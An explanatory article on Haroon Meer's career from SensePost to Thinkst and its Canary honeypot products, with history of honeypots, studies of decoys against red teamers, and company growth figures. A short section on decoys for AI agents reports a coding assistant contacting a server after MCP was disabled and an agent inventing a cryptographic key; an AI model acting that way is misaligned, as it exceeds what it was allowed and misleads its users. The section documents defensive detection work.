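# Haroon Meer: from SensePost to Thinkst and Thinkst Canary

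## From university computing to SensePost and the founding of Thinkst

Haroon Meer is a South African information-security researcher and the founder of Thinkst, a company that makes tools for defending computer networks. He is known for Thinkst's main product, Canary, a decoy device that raises an alarm when an intruder touches it, and for his many conference talks. *Haroon Meer*, a 2024 speaker biography from the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, credits him with contributions to several books and two decades of research, talks and keynotes. Before Thinkst, he spent most of a decade at SensePost, a Pretoria firm that clients paid to break into their networks.

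### Penetration testing

SensePost's business was penetration testing, which means making an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems and reporting what the testers found. The client and the testers first agree on which systems the testers may attack and by what methods (the scope). The testers then look for a way in, much as a criminal would. They may find a web application that passes visitors' input straight to its database, so that a carefully written entry can extract the database's contents (SQL injection). They may try a password that an employee has also used elsewhere, or send a forged email written to fool one particular person (spear phishing). From the first machine they break into, they move to others until they reach whatever the client most wants to protect or run out of time.

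Part of a penetration test's value is that it can find what nobody expected. In Thinkst's *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today* (2012), the text of a talk he gave in London after leaving SensePost, Meer mentions the unimportant machine that holds the passwords to everything else on the network, which a review of the network diagram would miss. The talk also shows how much a test leaves out. If one team gets in with a zero-day (a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker), another with SQL injection and reused passwords, and a third by spear phishing, each delivers a valid report that misses the other two routes. Meer thought a test suited a client who had already done a lot of work and wanted a yes-or-no answer on whether someone could still break in, but was the wrong purchase for a client asking how to become more secure.

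More important for Meer's later work, SensePost's testers usually got in without their clients noticing. In Saba's *Where are the Zuckerbergs of South Africa?* (2021), an interview for the *Mail & Guardian*, Meer said that almost nobody knew of the break-in until the testers handed over the report. The client had paid for the attack and knew roughly when to expect it.

### The University of Natal

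Meer started university in 1994, just as the internet was arriving in South Africa, according to Fin24's *The SA leader in global cyber security*, a shortened version of a 2017 article in the business magazine *Finweek*. He has always attributed much of his early success to that timing. He told Saba that a young lawyer or accountant competes with people who have forty years' experience, whereas everyone writing web pages then had only just started.

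Accounts of Meer's degrees differ. Fin24 reports that he has a commerce degree (BCom) from the University of Natal and a computer science degree from the University of South Africa (Unisa), which teaches by correspondence. Meer told Saba that he began a BSc in computer science at Natal and got his degree while working in the university's computer department. He did not mention commerce or Unisa. Both accounts could be true if he started in science, switched to commerce and finished his computer science by correspondence, but neither describes that sequence.

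He also told Saba that the computer department job lasted about ten years. Fin24 reports that he was at university from 1994 and at SensePost from 2001, which leaves only seven years, so either he kept the job for a while after joining SensePost or the ten is a loose recollection. He has been less specific about the work itself, though in a SensePost blog post he mentioned the time "when i was a sysadmin" (a systems administrator, who keeps an organisation's computers running). He thought little of the formal teaching. By his own account, he did "just about everything else" at university, including a lot of pool and soccer, and learned mostly through the job.

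### SensePost

Charl van der Walt and Roelof Temmingh, not Meer, came up with the idea for SensePost. They were colleagues at another company when they thought of it late in 1999, and they left their jobs to start the firm on 14 February 2000. Van der Walt told the story in SensePost's tenth-birthday letter (2010). They were 24 and had about US$6,000 between them. The idea of selling hacking as a service came mainly from Temmingh, the more experienced of the two. Luc de Graeve, the managing director of their old company, had resigned a few weeks before they did. He advised them, became a major shareholder and ran SensePost for eight years. Chris Erasmus, another former colleague, became a shareholder a few months after the start. Jaco van Graan followed as financial director and specialist in BS 7799, a British standard for managing information security.

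Meer came next. The partners had met him online while he was working at what van der Walt calls "Durban university" (the University of Natal had a campus in Durban), and they invited him to visit the office, then Temmingh's master bedroom. He later became a shareholder, a director and eventually technical director, and van der Walt calls him "in many ways the heart and soul of our business". So he was an early partner but not a founder, although van der Walt counts him among "the original people" later in the same letter, and Fin24 describes SensePost as a company that Meer had run with friends since 2001.

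Meer probably did join SensePost in 2001. *Canary's Royal origin story* (Gray, 2020), a Thinkst-sponsored episode of the *Risky Business* security podcast, also begins with his time at SensePost in that year. He may have joined in April, because he marked his "SensePostaversary" on the company blog on 1 April 2008, without saying which anniversary it was.

Meer became technical director later still. *Roelof Temmingh*, an undated author biography from O'Reilly, gives that title to Temmingh. Meer held it by July 2008 at the latest, when Doyle (2008) used it for him in *SensePost to present at Black Hat*. Biographical notes that describe Meer as technical director for the whole decade are therefore wrong.

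The firm had two publicly visible lines of business, security assessment and training. Assessment was the larger, and by 2007 the firm was selling it to clients on five continents. Its training course, Hacking By Numbers, covered scripting, networking and attackers' methods and tools. Doyle reported that SensePost expected more than 200 people to take the course at Black Hat in August 2008. Van der Walt's letter credits the conference's organisers with giving the firm access to clients worldwide. Published research supported both lines of business. According to SensePost's *Adolescence* (2013), the firm was writing about "SQL insertion" and advanced trojans (malicious programs that pose as harmless ones) a year after its founding. Meer became one of its regular speakers. The paper he and his colleague Marco Slaviero took to Black Hat in 2008 dealt with what an attacker does after gaining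 a foothold at the edge of a network but before getting past its inner defences, the same stage at which Canary watches for intruders.

### The sale to SecureData

On 23 August 2007, ITWeb's *SecureData buys 100% of SensePost in cash deal* announced that SecureData Holdings had bought all of SensePost for cash. SecureData, until recently called ERP.Com, was listed on the Johannesburg stock exchange, and its main security business was distributing other companies' products across Africa. The announcement gives no price, but it puts SensePost's turnover at more than R15 million (roughly US$2 million at the time) in the year to the end of February, after growth of over 20% in every year since its founding. SensePost kept its premises, brand and management, and two SecureData executives joined its board.

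In a brief post four days later, Meer wrote that SensePost had turned down many offers over the previous few years because "while the money was generally good, the fit was not", and that this deal would change very little in how the firm operated. Brett Parker of SecureData, however, told ITWeb that the group might "productise" some of the technology that SensePost's team had built. Meer eventually turned security research into products at his own company instead.

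The better date for the sale is 2007, because the announcement and Meer's post both come from the week of the deal, although Van der Walt's birthday letter twice gives 2008. The sale could also be confused with the acquisition by SecureData Europe that SensePost's blog index records on 1 November 2013, more than three years after Meer left.

Under the purchase agreement, three of the shareholders, van der Walt, Meer and van Graan, had to stay for a fixed term after the sale. Van der Walt does not give its length in his letter, which SensePost published on 15 February 2010, the day after the firm's tenth birthday. He first says that Meer's contract had expired, but in the next paragraph he says that the term had not yet ended and that SecureData had allowed Meer "to break a little early". The second statement is more detailed and presumably more exact. Either way, the parting was friendly,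 and van der Walt mentions that he still had to write a few words for Meer's farewell.

### From attack to defence

Meer's farewell post, *So long.. and thanks for everything*, appeared on the SensePost blog on 2 March 2010. He wrote that he had put years of energy into finding new ways to break things and break into them, and that it had been "incredibly fun". Now he hoped to aim "the same sort of bull-headedness at defending stuff", and to build solutions that would give applications and networks a fighting chance. He called this a slightly different focus, but the change was bigger than that, since SensePost's business was attacking systems.

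He gave the same explanation seven years later, telling Fin24 that SensePost had spent a lot of time on creative ways to defeat things and that with the new company he wanted to see whether the same effort could protect networks. This is his own account of his motives, and he had a company to promote both times, but he first gave it before Thinkst had a product to sell. He did not complain about penetration testing in the farewell post, and criticized it publicly only later.

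Thinkst's first customer was SecureData Holdings, the owner of SensePost. Thinkst was already doing some consulting for SecureData, according to the post, so Meer began with revenue and a client who knew his work. Later that month he opened the Thinkst blog with what he called an elevator pitch. It did not mention a product, but said that much was broken in the information-security industry and that "really important problems" were waiting for someone to work on them.

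Meer founded Thinkst about two and a half years after the sale of SensePost, and spent the time between working for SecureData under the terms of the sale. Some accounts imply that the founding immediately followed the sale. Fin24 says that "after selling SensePost in 2007, Meer and some of his team members started Thinkst", although the same article gives 2010 as the year Thinkst began. Of those team members, Slaviero did move to Thinkst, and by December 2013 he was presenting for it alongside Meer. But SensePost's blog index has posts by a "marco" as late as December 2010. If that is Slaviero, he stayed at SensePost for most of Thinkst's first year.

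### Thinkst before Canary

In its first years the company called itself Thinkst Applied Research and did many kinds of work, starting with consulting. In *haroon meer reveals his process for security research*, an interview that survives as an undated repost, Meer said that Thinkst was building custom solutions to niche security problems for customers. He said this work had interested him in how easily people can detect that someone is intercepting their traffic or has taken over their machines. He also mentioned a conference database that Thinkst was about to release. The database was out by June 2011, so the interview probably dates from the first half of that year, and Meer was interested in detection well before Canary.

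Most of the customers' identities are unknown. SecureData is the only one Meer named at the time. According to the notes to The Transit Lounge's *Haroon Meer* (2018), a podcast interview, he consulted for NATO and slept on the base at Quantico, the US Marine Corps station in Virginia. The notes give no dates, so he could just as easily have done this work during his SensePost years.

The first thing Thinkst sold by subscription was ThinkstScapes, which it launched in February 2011. Security researchers publish a great deal of their work as conference talks, and few companies have anyone with the time to follow them all. ThinkstScapes was to do the following for them, with a quarterly review that explained which new research mattered and why. It cost $8,000 a year. Subscribers also received "Ad Hoc" updates when something happened in between, and these proved more popular than Thinkst had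 expected. Thinkst (2011) listed four from the first three months:

- the break-in at HBGary, an American security contractor whose email the hacker collective Anonymous had published;
- Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into browsers and other software;
- the Comodo affair, in which an intruder obtained fraudulent versions of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites;
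- Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

The service was still running two years later. In February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant published a report that traced a long campaign of break-ins to a unit of the Chinese military, and Thinkst sent its subscribers an update within about a week. Meer and Slaviero (2013) showed a page of the update under the heading "China Did It" in *2013*, a year-end webcast for Black Hat.

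The conference database came from the same interest. It collected details of security conferences and their speakers, and graphed which researchers had worked together. Thinkst first filled it by scraping conference websites, which left errors. In a post to a security mailing list, Meer asked organisers to upload their own speaker lists instead. In 2013 the company added Consli, a scheduling and feedback tool for conferences.

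In between, Thinkst released smaller projects such as a browser extension for encrypting Gmail messages, an app that read what people typed on a touchscreen by watching the keys light up, and a small Mac program called iTried. iTried took a photograph whenever somebody disturbed the screensaver and could post the picture to Twitter. It was more or less a joke, and one advertised use was keeping track of your own haircut, but it rested on the same idea as Canary, which is to put an alarm on something that nobody else should touch.

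Signalnoi.se, an early Thinkst product, had little to do with security. It tracked how news stories were doing on a publisher's own site, on its competitors' sites and on social media, so that editors could adjust their coverage while a story was still developing. Meer built it with Mohamed Nanabhay, the former head of online at Al Jazeera English, whom he had known for years and had once tried to recruit to SensePost. Tullett (2012), in *South Africans win Knight News Challenge*, traces the idea to the Arab Spring, when Al Jazeera was running a story about leaked Palestinian documents and saw that its audience cared far more about Egypt. Thinkst wrote in *Introducing.. Signalnoi.se* (2013) that it had come across the problem while doing security work for "a well known media organisation".

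In June 2012 Signalnoi.se was among the winners of the Knight News Challenge, an American foundation's competition for journalism projects. Knight Foundation's *Winners in Knight News Challenge* says that the money came from a fund for investing in commercial start-ups, and Nieman Lab (2012) describes it as a venture capital investment of undisclosed size. Thinkst grew without investors, and this is a minor exception. Knight's stake was in Signalnoi.se, which had its own co-founder, but Thinkst counted Signalnoi.se among its projects.

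Phish5, which Thinkst released in June 2013, came closer to a real product business. It too began with a client, whose staff kept receiving convincing fake emails from attackers who imitated the organisation's own domain. Filters had not stopped the emails. Meer told TechCentral that the client needed a way to phish its own staff and find out who was most vulnerable. Phish5 let a customer enter a list of employees, write a fake email, build a fake login page and send the email to the people on the list. It then recorded who opened the message, who clicked and who typed in a password. Customers could repeat the test to see whether the same people fell for it again. By default they could target only addresses on their own domain, and anyone who wanted to test other organisations had to pass a check first.

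Phish5 in effect let clients run one kind of attack from a penetration test without the testers. Thinkst's *Phish your company, before someone else does!* (2013) promised that a new user could have a campaign running in under five minutes. Phish5 cost $99 for five campaigns of up to 10,000 addresses each, or $499 for a month of unlimited use. Meer said the price was meant to be low enough for a manager to buy it without much deliberation. He described the company's model to TechCentral as "build cool stuff, put it out there" and then look for the next thing. Phish5 lasted longer than most of the products Thinkst built this way. In 2017 Fin24 still listed a phishing test as one of the company's two products, although by then Canary brought in most of the money.

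In his notes to the 2020 podcast, Gray writes that Meer also created an anonymous whistleblower platform for "a major broadcaster" and worked "for actual royalty" in Doha, Qatar. Gray names neither client and gives no dates for either job.

Al Jazeera is the obvious candidate for the broadcaster. It is based in Doha, and in January 2011 it opened an online drop-box for leaked documents, the night before it released almost 1,700 papers on the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. Later that year it was preparing to relaunch the drop-box after a technical review meant to protect sources better, according to the trade-press report *Al Jazeera to relaunch Transparency Unit drop-box in 'coming weeks'*. Meer's friend Nanabhay had spent eight years there, and Meer wrote an article on cyber-war for Al Jazeera in June 2011 (Thinkst, 2011). This evidence is circumstantial. Thinkst publicly described the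 broadcaster only as "a well known media organisation", and Meer could have built the original drop-box, the relaunched one or something for a different broadcaster.

The royal client is even more obscure. According to the podcast's title, the Doha work was part of Canary's origin, which would put it before 2015, but the notes contain no description of the work or how it led to a product.

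## Thinkst Canary: how it works and the argument for it

Canary is a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Lance Spitzner, who helped start the Honeynet Project research group, defined a honeypot as a decoy resource whose value lies in being probed, attacked or compromised. His was one of the first widely accepted definitions, according to *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016).

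People use honeypots for two purposes. A researcher who wants to study attackers lets them break in and records what they do. The decoy then has to stay convincing for hours or days, and somebody has to make sure that the intruder does not use it to attack other people. A defender who only wants to know that an intruder has arrived needs much less, because the decoy only has to be convincing until the intruder first touches it.

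### Honeypots before Canary

In Thinkst's *Bring back the Honeypots*, the annotated slides of a 2015 talk, Meer and Slaviero start the modern history of honeypots with two stories from around 1990. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Clifford Stoll describes how he planted fake documents, with an alarm on them, to keep an intruder busy. Bill Cheswick lured an intruder into a sealed-off imitation system he called the Jail, and decided afterwards that it was "not worth the effort". Meer and Slaviero disagreed, because the exercise seemed to have exposed compromised machines at Stanford that nobody had known about.

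The Honeynet Project formed in 1999, when little was known about who attacked networks or how. *Low Interaction Honeypots Revisited* (Watson, 2015) describes the two kinds of honeypot the project's members could choose between. High-interaction honeypots were complete systems that an intruder could really take over. They gave the best data but were risky and laborious to run. Low-interaction honeypots, programs that only imitated a few network services, were cheap and fairly safe but gave poorer data. Watson lists detecting compromised machines inside an organisation among their uses.

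Thinkst did not invent the honeypot as an internal alarm, and it was not the first company to sell honeypots. Recourse Technologies sold one called ManTrap, which Symantec acquired with the company in 2002 and then discontinued, according to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser. The main thing Thinkst changed was the amount of work involved.

### How Canary raises an alert

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment and an intruder gains control of the employee's laptop. The laptop probably does not hold what the intruder wants, so the intruder next tries to reach other machines on the same network, which is called lateral movement. To do this, the intruder has to find out what other machines are there.

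The owner has already plugged in a Canary and set it to look like a Windows file server, though it could also imitate a router, a web server or a storage device. In Thinkst's *A Bird’s-eye view* (2024), the intruder looks for shared folders with a tool called ShareFinder. The Canary can join the organisation's Windows domain and offer the same hidden administrative folders as a real Windows machine, so it turns up in the search. When the tool tries one of those folders, the Canary reports the access to a management console, and the owner gets a text message or an email. The Canary doesn't block anything, so somebody still has to read the message, find the laptop and get the intruder out.

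Meer told Tullett (2015), in *Thinkst unveils honeypot tool*, that customers should be able to ignore the console until a message arrived. The device hides its reports to the console in normal-looking network traffic so that an eavesdropping intruder does not notice them.

A Canary alert reliably means that something touched the decoy, but the cause may not be an intruder. TechCentral overstated the case in 2017 when it wrote that a Canary can produce no false positives because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. Meer gave Tullett the example of a user who opens a sensitive-looking document on a Canary and "might just be curious". If the same user then scanned a second Canary that was posing as a web server, he thought, that would definitely deserve investigation.

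This is why Meer, in his 2020 interview with Gray, rejected the label "deception company" and called Canary a detection company. In August 2015 SANS, a security training organisation, remarked that "deception" had become the industry's new word for honeypots. The word suggests an elaborate effort to mislead an intruder, whereas Canary only needs to mislead intruders until they first touch it. Meer has since relaxed about the word, and Gray (2024), in *Thinkst Canary's decade of deception*, attributes the phrase "decade of deception" to him.

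### The launch and the free versions

Thinkst launched Canary in May 2015. The first version was a customised Linux system on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The $5,000 starting package contained two sensors, the management console, and two annual licences covering updates, support and maintenance. Meer told Tullett that a Canary took two and a half minutes to deploy, though other Thinkst accounts from the same year give three or five minutes. A reader of the launch post, Thinkst's *Introducing our newest creation*, commented "So, it's a honeypot". The company agreed, and added that people would actually use this one.

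In August 2015 Thinkst released OpenCanary, a free, open-source honeypot written in Python that installs with a single command. For some services it shows only a fake greeting. For others, such as file sharing, it runs something close to the real thing. Its developers did not try to imitate each network protocol completely, because an intruder usually gives a useful signal, such as a login attempt, in the first few exchanges. The internet telephony module took 18 lines of code. At its release OpenCanary had more modules than the commercial Canary. According to Insinuator, a security blog whose writer had seen the talk, paying customers got a hosted console, ready-made devices, support and a more polished product.

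Thinkst released Canarytokens at the same time. A Canarytoken is a decoy item, such as a document or access key, that sends an alert when someone uses it. The simplest is a unique web address. Thinkst's server records which user it gave each address to, and emails that user when anyone visits it. A Word document can contain such an address and request it when opened. Another type uses a unique domain name and sends the alert when a computer looks the name up, so it works even if the intruder never loads a page.

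Meer and Slaviero took the idea as far as buying a Bing advertisement for a meaningless string of characters, which they hid on a machine. Anyone who found the string and searched for it saw the advertisement, and Bing then emailed Meer and Slaviero that it had shown their ad. They credited the general idea to Spafford and Kim (1994) and Spitzner's "honeytokens" (2003), and before that to mapmakers who drew imaginary towns to catch copyists.

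The free service has offered decoy keys for Amazon's cloud since 2017, and hundreds of thousands of people use the service, according to Risky Business' *Why Thinkst gives its honeytoken tech away for free*. In July 2017 Thinkst was also testing two products for places where nobody can plug in a physical device: Virtual Canary, which runs on a customer's virtual servers, and Cloud Canary, which runs in Amazon's cloud.

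### Decoys for AI agents

In June 2026 Thinkst released a Canarytoken for intruders who use AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step. Agents often use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and developers keep a file listing the MCP servers that their agents may use. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes the token, which is a decoy entry for that file. When an agent finds the entry, it connects to Thinkst's server and requests a list of tools, some of which appear to provide passwords and keys. The owner can choose to be alerted when an agent connects or only when it calls one of the tools. Thinkst recommends the first setting for organisations that do not use MCP and the second for those that do.

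The token sometimes works even where an organisation has disabled MCP. In Thinkst's demonstration, a coding assistant read the file anyway and wrote its own commands to contact the server. Thinkst counts this as a bonus, but the demonstration used an ordinary assistant, not an attacker's, so an alert may come from an employee's software doing more than it was asked to.

Thinkst followed this in September with Agent Provocateur, a setting that makes a Canary pose as a web service offering to help visiting agents. It asks them what they plan to do next and which username they run under. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents built on a range of models were deceived every time in the company's own test networks, but it does not give the number of runs. One agent made up a cryptographic key when asked for one, so the alert is more useful than the answers.

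### "Bring Back the Honeypots"

Meer and Slaviero presented OpenCanary and Canarytokens at Black Hat on 5 August 2015, as part of a general argument for honeypots. They started from the premise that organisations do not notice intruders. *Bring Back the Honeypots* (Meer and Slaviero, 2015), the abstract of the talk, cited Verizon's annual breach report for the finding that most companies first hear of a breach from somebody else. In the talk they pointed to the retailer Target, where intruders lurked for months despite a large security team, and to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which learned only after Edward Snowden had left that he had been copying its files.

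They said that breaches went unnoticed for "months or years" but gave no average. "About 300 days" would be too high for a typical breach today, and probably was then. The usual measure is dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant publishes the median for the incidents it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts it at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. For 2015 it was 146 days, according to a trade-press report reposted by Fixed Intel. Averages tend to be higher because a few very long intrusions pull them up. In 2017, TechCentral quoted a Ponemon Institute figure for South African organisations, which took an average of 155 days to identify a breach.

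The drop in the median from 146 days to 14 weakens the premise, but less than it seems to. Ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand payment, so more ransomware shortens the median even if defenders get no faster at detecting intruders. The median also leaves out breaches that nobody has found yet. For espionage it was still 122 days in 2025, and intrusions with one piece of malware, Brickstorm, lasted nearly 400. But Canary may also miss the Brickstorm intrusions, because the malware runs on equipment at the edge of the network, such as VPN devices. Intruders there can read passwords and data passing through without going on to workstations and servers, and a decoy file server won't catch them if they never look for file servers.

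The point about victims hearing of breaches from outsiders has held up less well. In 2025, victims in Mandiant's cases found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024.

Meer and Slaviero then argued in the talk that honeypots could reveal these intruders. They compared network defence to a chess game in which the attacker sees the whole board and the defender sees half of it. With decoys in place, the defender still sees only half, but the attacker can no longer trust what he sees. Inside a network full of decoys, a single mistake can reveal the attacker, which reverses the common saying in security that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

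To argue that honeypots were useful, Meer and Slaviero first had to explain why hardly anyone ran them. Their evidence that honeypots had failed was a graph of messages to a honeypot mailing list, which peaked in 2003 and then collapsed. This is weak, since people leave mailing lists for many reasons, but their explanations for the failure are more convincing. Honeypots took work to install, so busy security teams put them off. They were hard to sell because a good one does nothing during a demonstration. And the people who promoted them were mostly researchers who wanted to study attackers, which looked like a luxury to anyone with a long list of things to fix.

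### Objections and replies

Some people told Meer and Slaviero that decoys would only start an arms race. They answered with two charts of nuclear warheads. The first showed the United States and the Soviet Union, which had an arms race with tens of thousands of warheads each. The second showed the United States and North Korea, which are not in an arms race because North Korea has fewer than 30. They argued that defenders were in North Korea's position, so a real arms race would be an improvement. It is a good joke, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because honeypot developers had already been in an arms race for years. Watson, who posted his article the day after the talk, describes repeated rounds in which somebody published a way to detect a honeypot and its developers changed the code. He thought this cycle improved the tools in the long run.

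Companies also worried that a decoy would give intruders one more machine to take over. Meer and Slaviero replied that the risk could be reduced, for example by supporting few protocols and writing the software in Python, which is less exposed to a common class of memory errors. They also argued that even a compromised honeypot has done its job if it sends one alert first. They had little patience for the objection beyond that, because the companies raising it usually had very old, unpatched Windows machines on the same network.

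Security teams may ignore alerts if there are too many. Target had detection software, but it produced so many false alarms that the security team switched some of them off, according to TechCentral. OpenCanary came with a companion program that combined related events, such as a slow scan touching several decoys, into one notification. The better protection against excessive alerts is that decoys inside a network should see almost no traffic. Meer and Slaviero expected far fewer than ten events a day and wanted each alert to be worth investigating.

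They called the complaint that a skilled attacker can recognise a honeypot "almost perfectly the wrong argument". In 2004 researchers had shown how to detect Sebek, a tool for secretly recording what intruders typed on a honeypot. But the people who broke into Target were not running such checks, and Sebek would have helped there anyway. Watson partly agreed. He expected attackers would always find ways to identify simple honeypots, and advanced attackers would not be distracted for long, but he thought the decoys might still catch their first probes. An attacker usually has to contact a decoy to examine it, which sets off the alarm.

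The strongest objection is that an intruder may never probe a decoy. For example, in a network of 500 hosts, 5 of them decoys, an intruder who probes 50 different hosts at random has a 450/500 chance of missing the first decoy, then a 449/499 chance of missing the second, and so on. The five fractions multiply to about 0.59, so the intruder has about a 41% chance of probing at least one decoy. Probing 200 hosts raises that chance to about 92%. With only the two Canaries from the launch package, the chance for 50 probes falls to 19%.

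Real intruders do not probe at random. An intruder who scans the whole network will hit every decoy, but one who quietly reads existing traffic and files may hit none. So Meer and Slaviero wanted to leave references to the decoys where intruders look, such as in directories and command histories. They had written an experimental tool, Hadeda, named after a noisy South African bird, that sent fake traffic mentioning the honeypots to other machines on the network. They did not settle what density of decoys was right, and they admitted that they had made up the graph on their slide about the trade-off between the number of decoys and the number of references.

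### Experiments with human attackers

The Tularosa study tested decoys on professional penetration testers, also called red teamers. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 123 of them. Each spent a day alone attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. The researchers added 50 decoys for about half of the participants. These decoys answered scans like real machines but resisted every attack. The researchers also told some participants in each half that the network might contain deception. This made four groups, including one that had neither decoys nor a warning.

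Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. The first alert came after an average of 21 minutes among those who had no warning and 12 minutes among those who did. Some of those who were warned went looking for the deception instead of being more careful. Participants also wasted a lot of effort on decoys, which were the targets of 52% of the commands that named a target address. Among participants who had no warning, those without decoys reported an average of 8.4 successful attacks and those with decoys reported 2.3. Among those who were warned, the averages were 4.8 and 1.9. Thirteen participants without decoys stole valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys, a difference just short of statistical significance.

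Only one participant correctly identified a decoy, and he also mistook several real machines for decoys. Some participants who were warned of deception but faced no decoys blamed deception for their failures, although the warning alone had no reliable measured effect.

These results support the talk's main claim, that simple decoys can catch skilled people early. They are much weaker evidence of how well a handful of Canaries would do, because half of all the machines in the decoy networks were decoys, compared with 1% in the illustration above. The participants also had only a day and faced no real consequences if they were noticed, which probably made them less cautious than real intruders.

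An earlier, smaller study shows what can happen when attackers are better prepared. In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) describes a three-person red team that attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. In the first round, the team did not know about the decoys and aimed 83% of its attacks at them, although they made up only 19% of the machines. Before the last round, the team read the decoy system's user guide and marketing material and learned what would trigger an alert. It then avoided detection by using slower, older methods and not sending packets on the network. Ferguson-Walter, who works for the NSA, counts the slowdown as a gain for the defender, but a product meant to raise an alarm has failed if attackers avoid detection.

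Neither study tested Canary, and Ferguson-Walter notes that there is little public evidence on how well any particular commercial product works. Thinkst's own evidence comes from customers. Slaviero (2019) told a conference that data from more than 600 commercial deployments showed internal honeypots to be "remarkably effective" at detecting breaches, but he was describing his employer's product. The software company Grafana Labs had hidden decoy Amazon keys among the secrets in its code repositories, and in April 2025 an intruder used one. Grafana Labs reports in *Canary tokens* that the alert arrived immediately and showed exactly where the intruder had got in, and that the company contained the intrusion before anyone changed its code or reached customer data.

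## Growing Thinkst without outside investment

Thinkst paid for Canary out of its own revenue and took no money from outside investors, an approach known as bootstrapping. Many young technology companies instead raise venture capital from investors who buy part of the company, often before it makes a profit, and hope to get their money back when it is sold or lists on a stock exchange.

Selling hardware makes bootstrapping harder, because the company has to pay for parts before it can sell the finished devices. But Canary's customers also pay for a licence every year, so a customer who stays is worth far more than the first sale. Companies that sell subscriptions usually measure their size by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of their current subscriptions. A customer who pays $7,500 a year adds that amount to ARR until they leave. ARR excludes one-off income such as consulting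 fees. It also excludes costs, so a company with a high ARR can still lose money.

### From five people to $19 million a year

Meer described Canary's growth in Thinkst's *We bootstrapped to $11 million in ARR*, which he published in March 2021. Thinkst worked on Canary privately for about a year before launching it in mid-2015, and had five people in its early days. By March 2021 it had 22 people, and its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $11 million, or $500,000 per person. Meer wrote that the company had been profitable since "year-1". He presumably meant Canary's first year, because Thinkst had been selling consulting and other products since 2010.

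In June 2022, Business Insider's *Why CEO Haroon Meer of developer darling Thinkst Canary is not straying* reported that Thinkst had grown from 25 to 33 employees while its client base had more than doubled. The article still put revenue at $11 million a year, which was probably the figure from 15 months earlier, since revenue is unlikely to have stayed flat while the number of clients doubled.

In October 2024, Meer wrote in Thinkst's *RSAC/Blackhat booths don’t have to suck* that the company had "crossed $19m in ARR last year", meaning 2023. TWiT, a podcast network that carries Thinkst's advertisements, puts the company's current ARR at about the same figure on an undated page for sponsors. Thinkst's ARR was $11 million in early 2021, so it grew by between 22% and 35% a year, depending on the month in 2023 when it reached $19 million. If no customer paid less than the $7,500 entry price,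 Thinkst had at most about 2,500 customers by then.

These figures all come from the company. Thinkst is privately owned, and Meer gave no accounts to support the claim of profit, writing that "we're not going to dive into numbers".

Thinkst did receive a little outside money before Canary. The Knight Foundation invested in Signalnoi.se, and according to Business Insider, Thinkst also got a $130,000 grant in 2013 from the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports software against censorship and surveillance. Unlike an investment, a grant normally gives the funder no share in the company.

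In January 2026 Thinkst bought all of DeceptIQ, a British firm that Meer described as "built by red-teamers". He wrote that in ten years of Canary he had never seen "such a strong natural alignment", but he did not give a price or say what would happen to DeceptIQ's products. SecurityWeek (2026) listed the purchase among the month's deals. Later in the year, Thinkst connected Canary to Google's security operations service, so that analysts using the service can handle Canary alerts alongside their other cases. It also released Package Proxy, a tool it had built for its own use against attacks that arrive through third-party software.

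### How Meer explains the growth

Meer promised customers that Canary would be very easy to deploy and would not overwhelm them with alerts. He knew that paying $7,500 for a security tool over the internet took "a leap of faith", and wrote in the 2021 post that all five people at Thinkst had worked "like crazy" to keep their word. As the company grew, it made rules to help keep these promises. Salespeople could not promise a new feature until the product team had confirmed it, and anyone in sales or support could take a problem to the engineers. Meer told Andrew Askins, who advises software companies on design, that it would be a "nobody-goes-home problem" if a Canary failed to raise an alert when it should have.

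Keeping the product simple also meant turning down or delaying work. Other companies in the field quickly produced decoys for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in the cloud. Thinkst held back for a long time because it did not think decoys would catch real attacks on Kubernetes, given how those attacks worked. It also dropped a redesign of the Canary console after perhaps a year and a half. Customers who had tried the redesign liked it, but Meer thought it felt heavy, though at first he could not say why.

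He told Askins that Thinkst used few metrics. It wanted to gain new customers, lose few existing ones and have a high Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of surveyed customers who are enthusiastic about recommending a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic. Thinkst scored 80 in its most recent survey as of March 2021, so at least 80% of respondents were enthusiastic.

According to the same account, Thinkst had never raised its prices and had kept almost all of its first-year customers, some of whom were spending more than ten times as much as at the start. The claim about prices is hard to check. The starting package cost $5,000 at launch and $7,500 in both the 2021 and 2024 posts, so the claim can only be true if the package also changed, for example by including more devices.

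Much of the growth came from customers who started small. Most hear about Canary from someone they trust and buy a few, according to Thinkst's 2024 post. Within a year, the devices have typically caught the customer's penetration testers or real attackers, and the customer orders more. Penetration testing, Meer's old business, thus helps sell his product. Some customers who pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year have never met anyone from Thinkst.

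Thinkst does no outbound sales, so it does not approach people who have not asked to hear from it. It does not advertise in airports or pay the analyst firms that advise large companies on what to buy. Instead it collects unprompted praise from Twitter on a web page that Meer called "probably our top sales person". It also pays for advertising on TWiT and sponsors episodes of *Risky Business*. Meer noticed that a number of visitors to the company's first trade-show booth knew Canary from *Risky Business*.

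That booth was at the 2018 RSA Conference, a huge security trade show in San Francisco. When Meer had walked around the show a year earlier and asked exhibitors whether it was worth the money, most leaned towards saying that they got little out of it but that staying away would look bad. Thinkst took the smallest booth available, and he published the whole bill in Thinkst's *Considering an RSAC Expo booth?* (2018):

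| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Floor space, 10 by 10 feet | $14,000 |
| Carpet, frame, posters and furniture | $6,808 |
| Television and internet connection | $470 |
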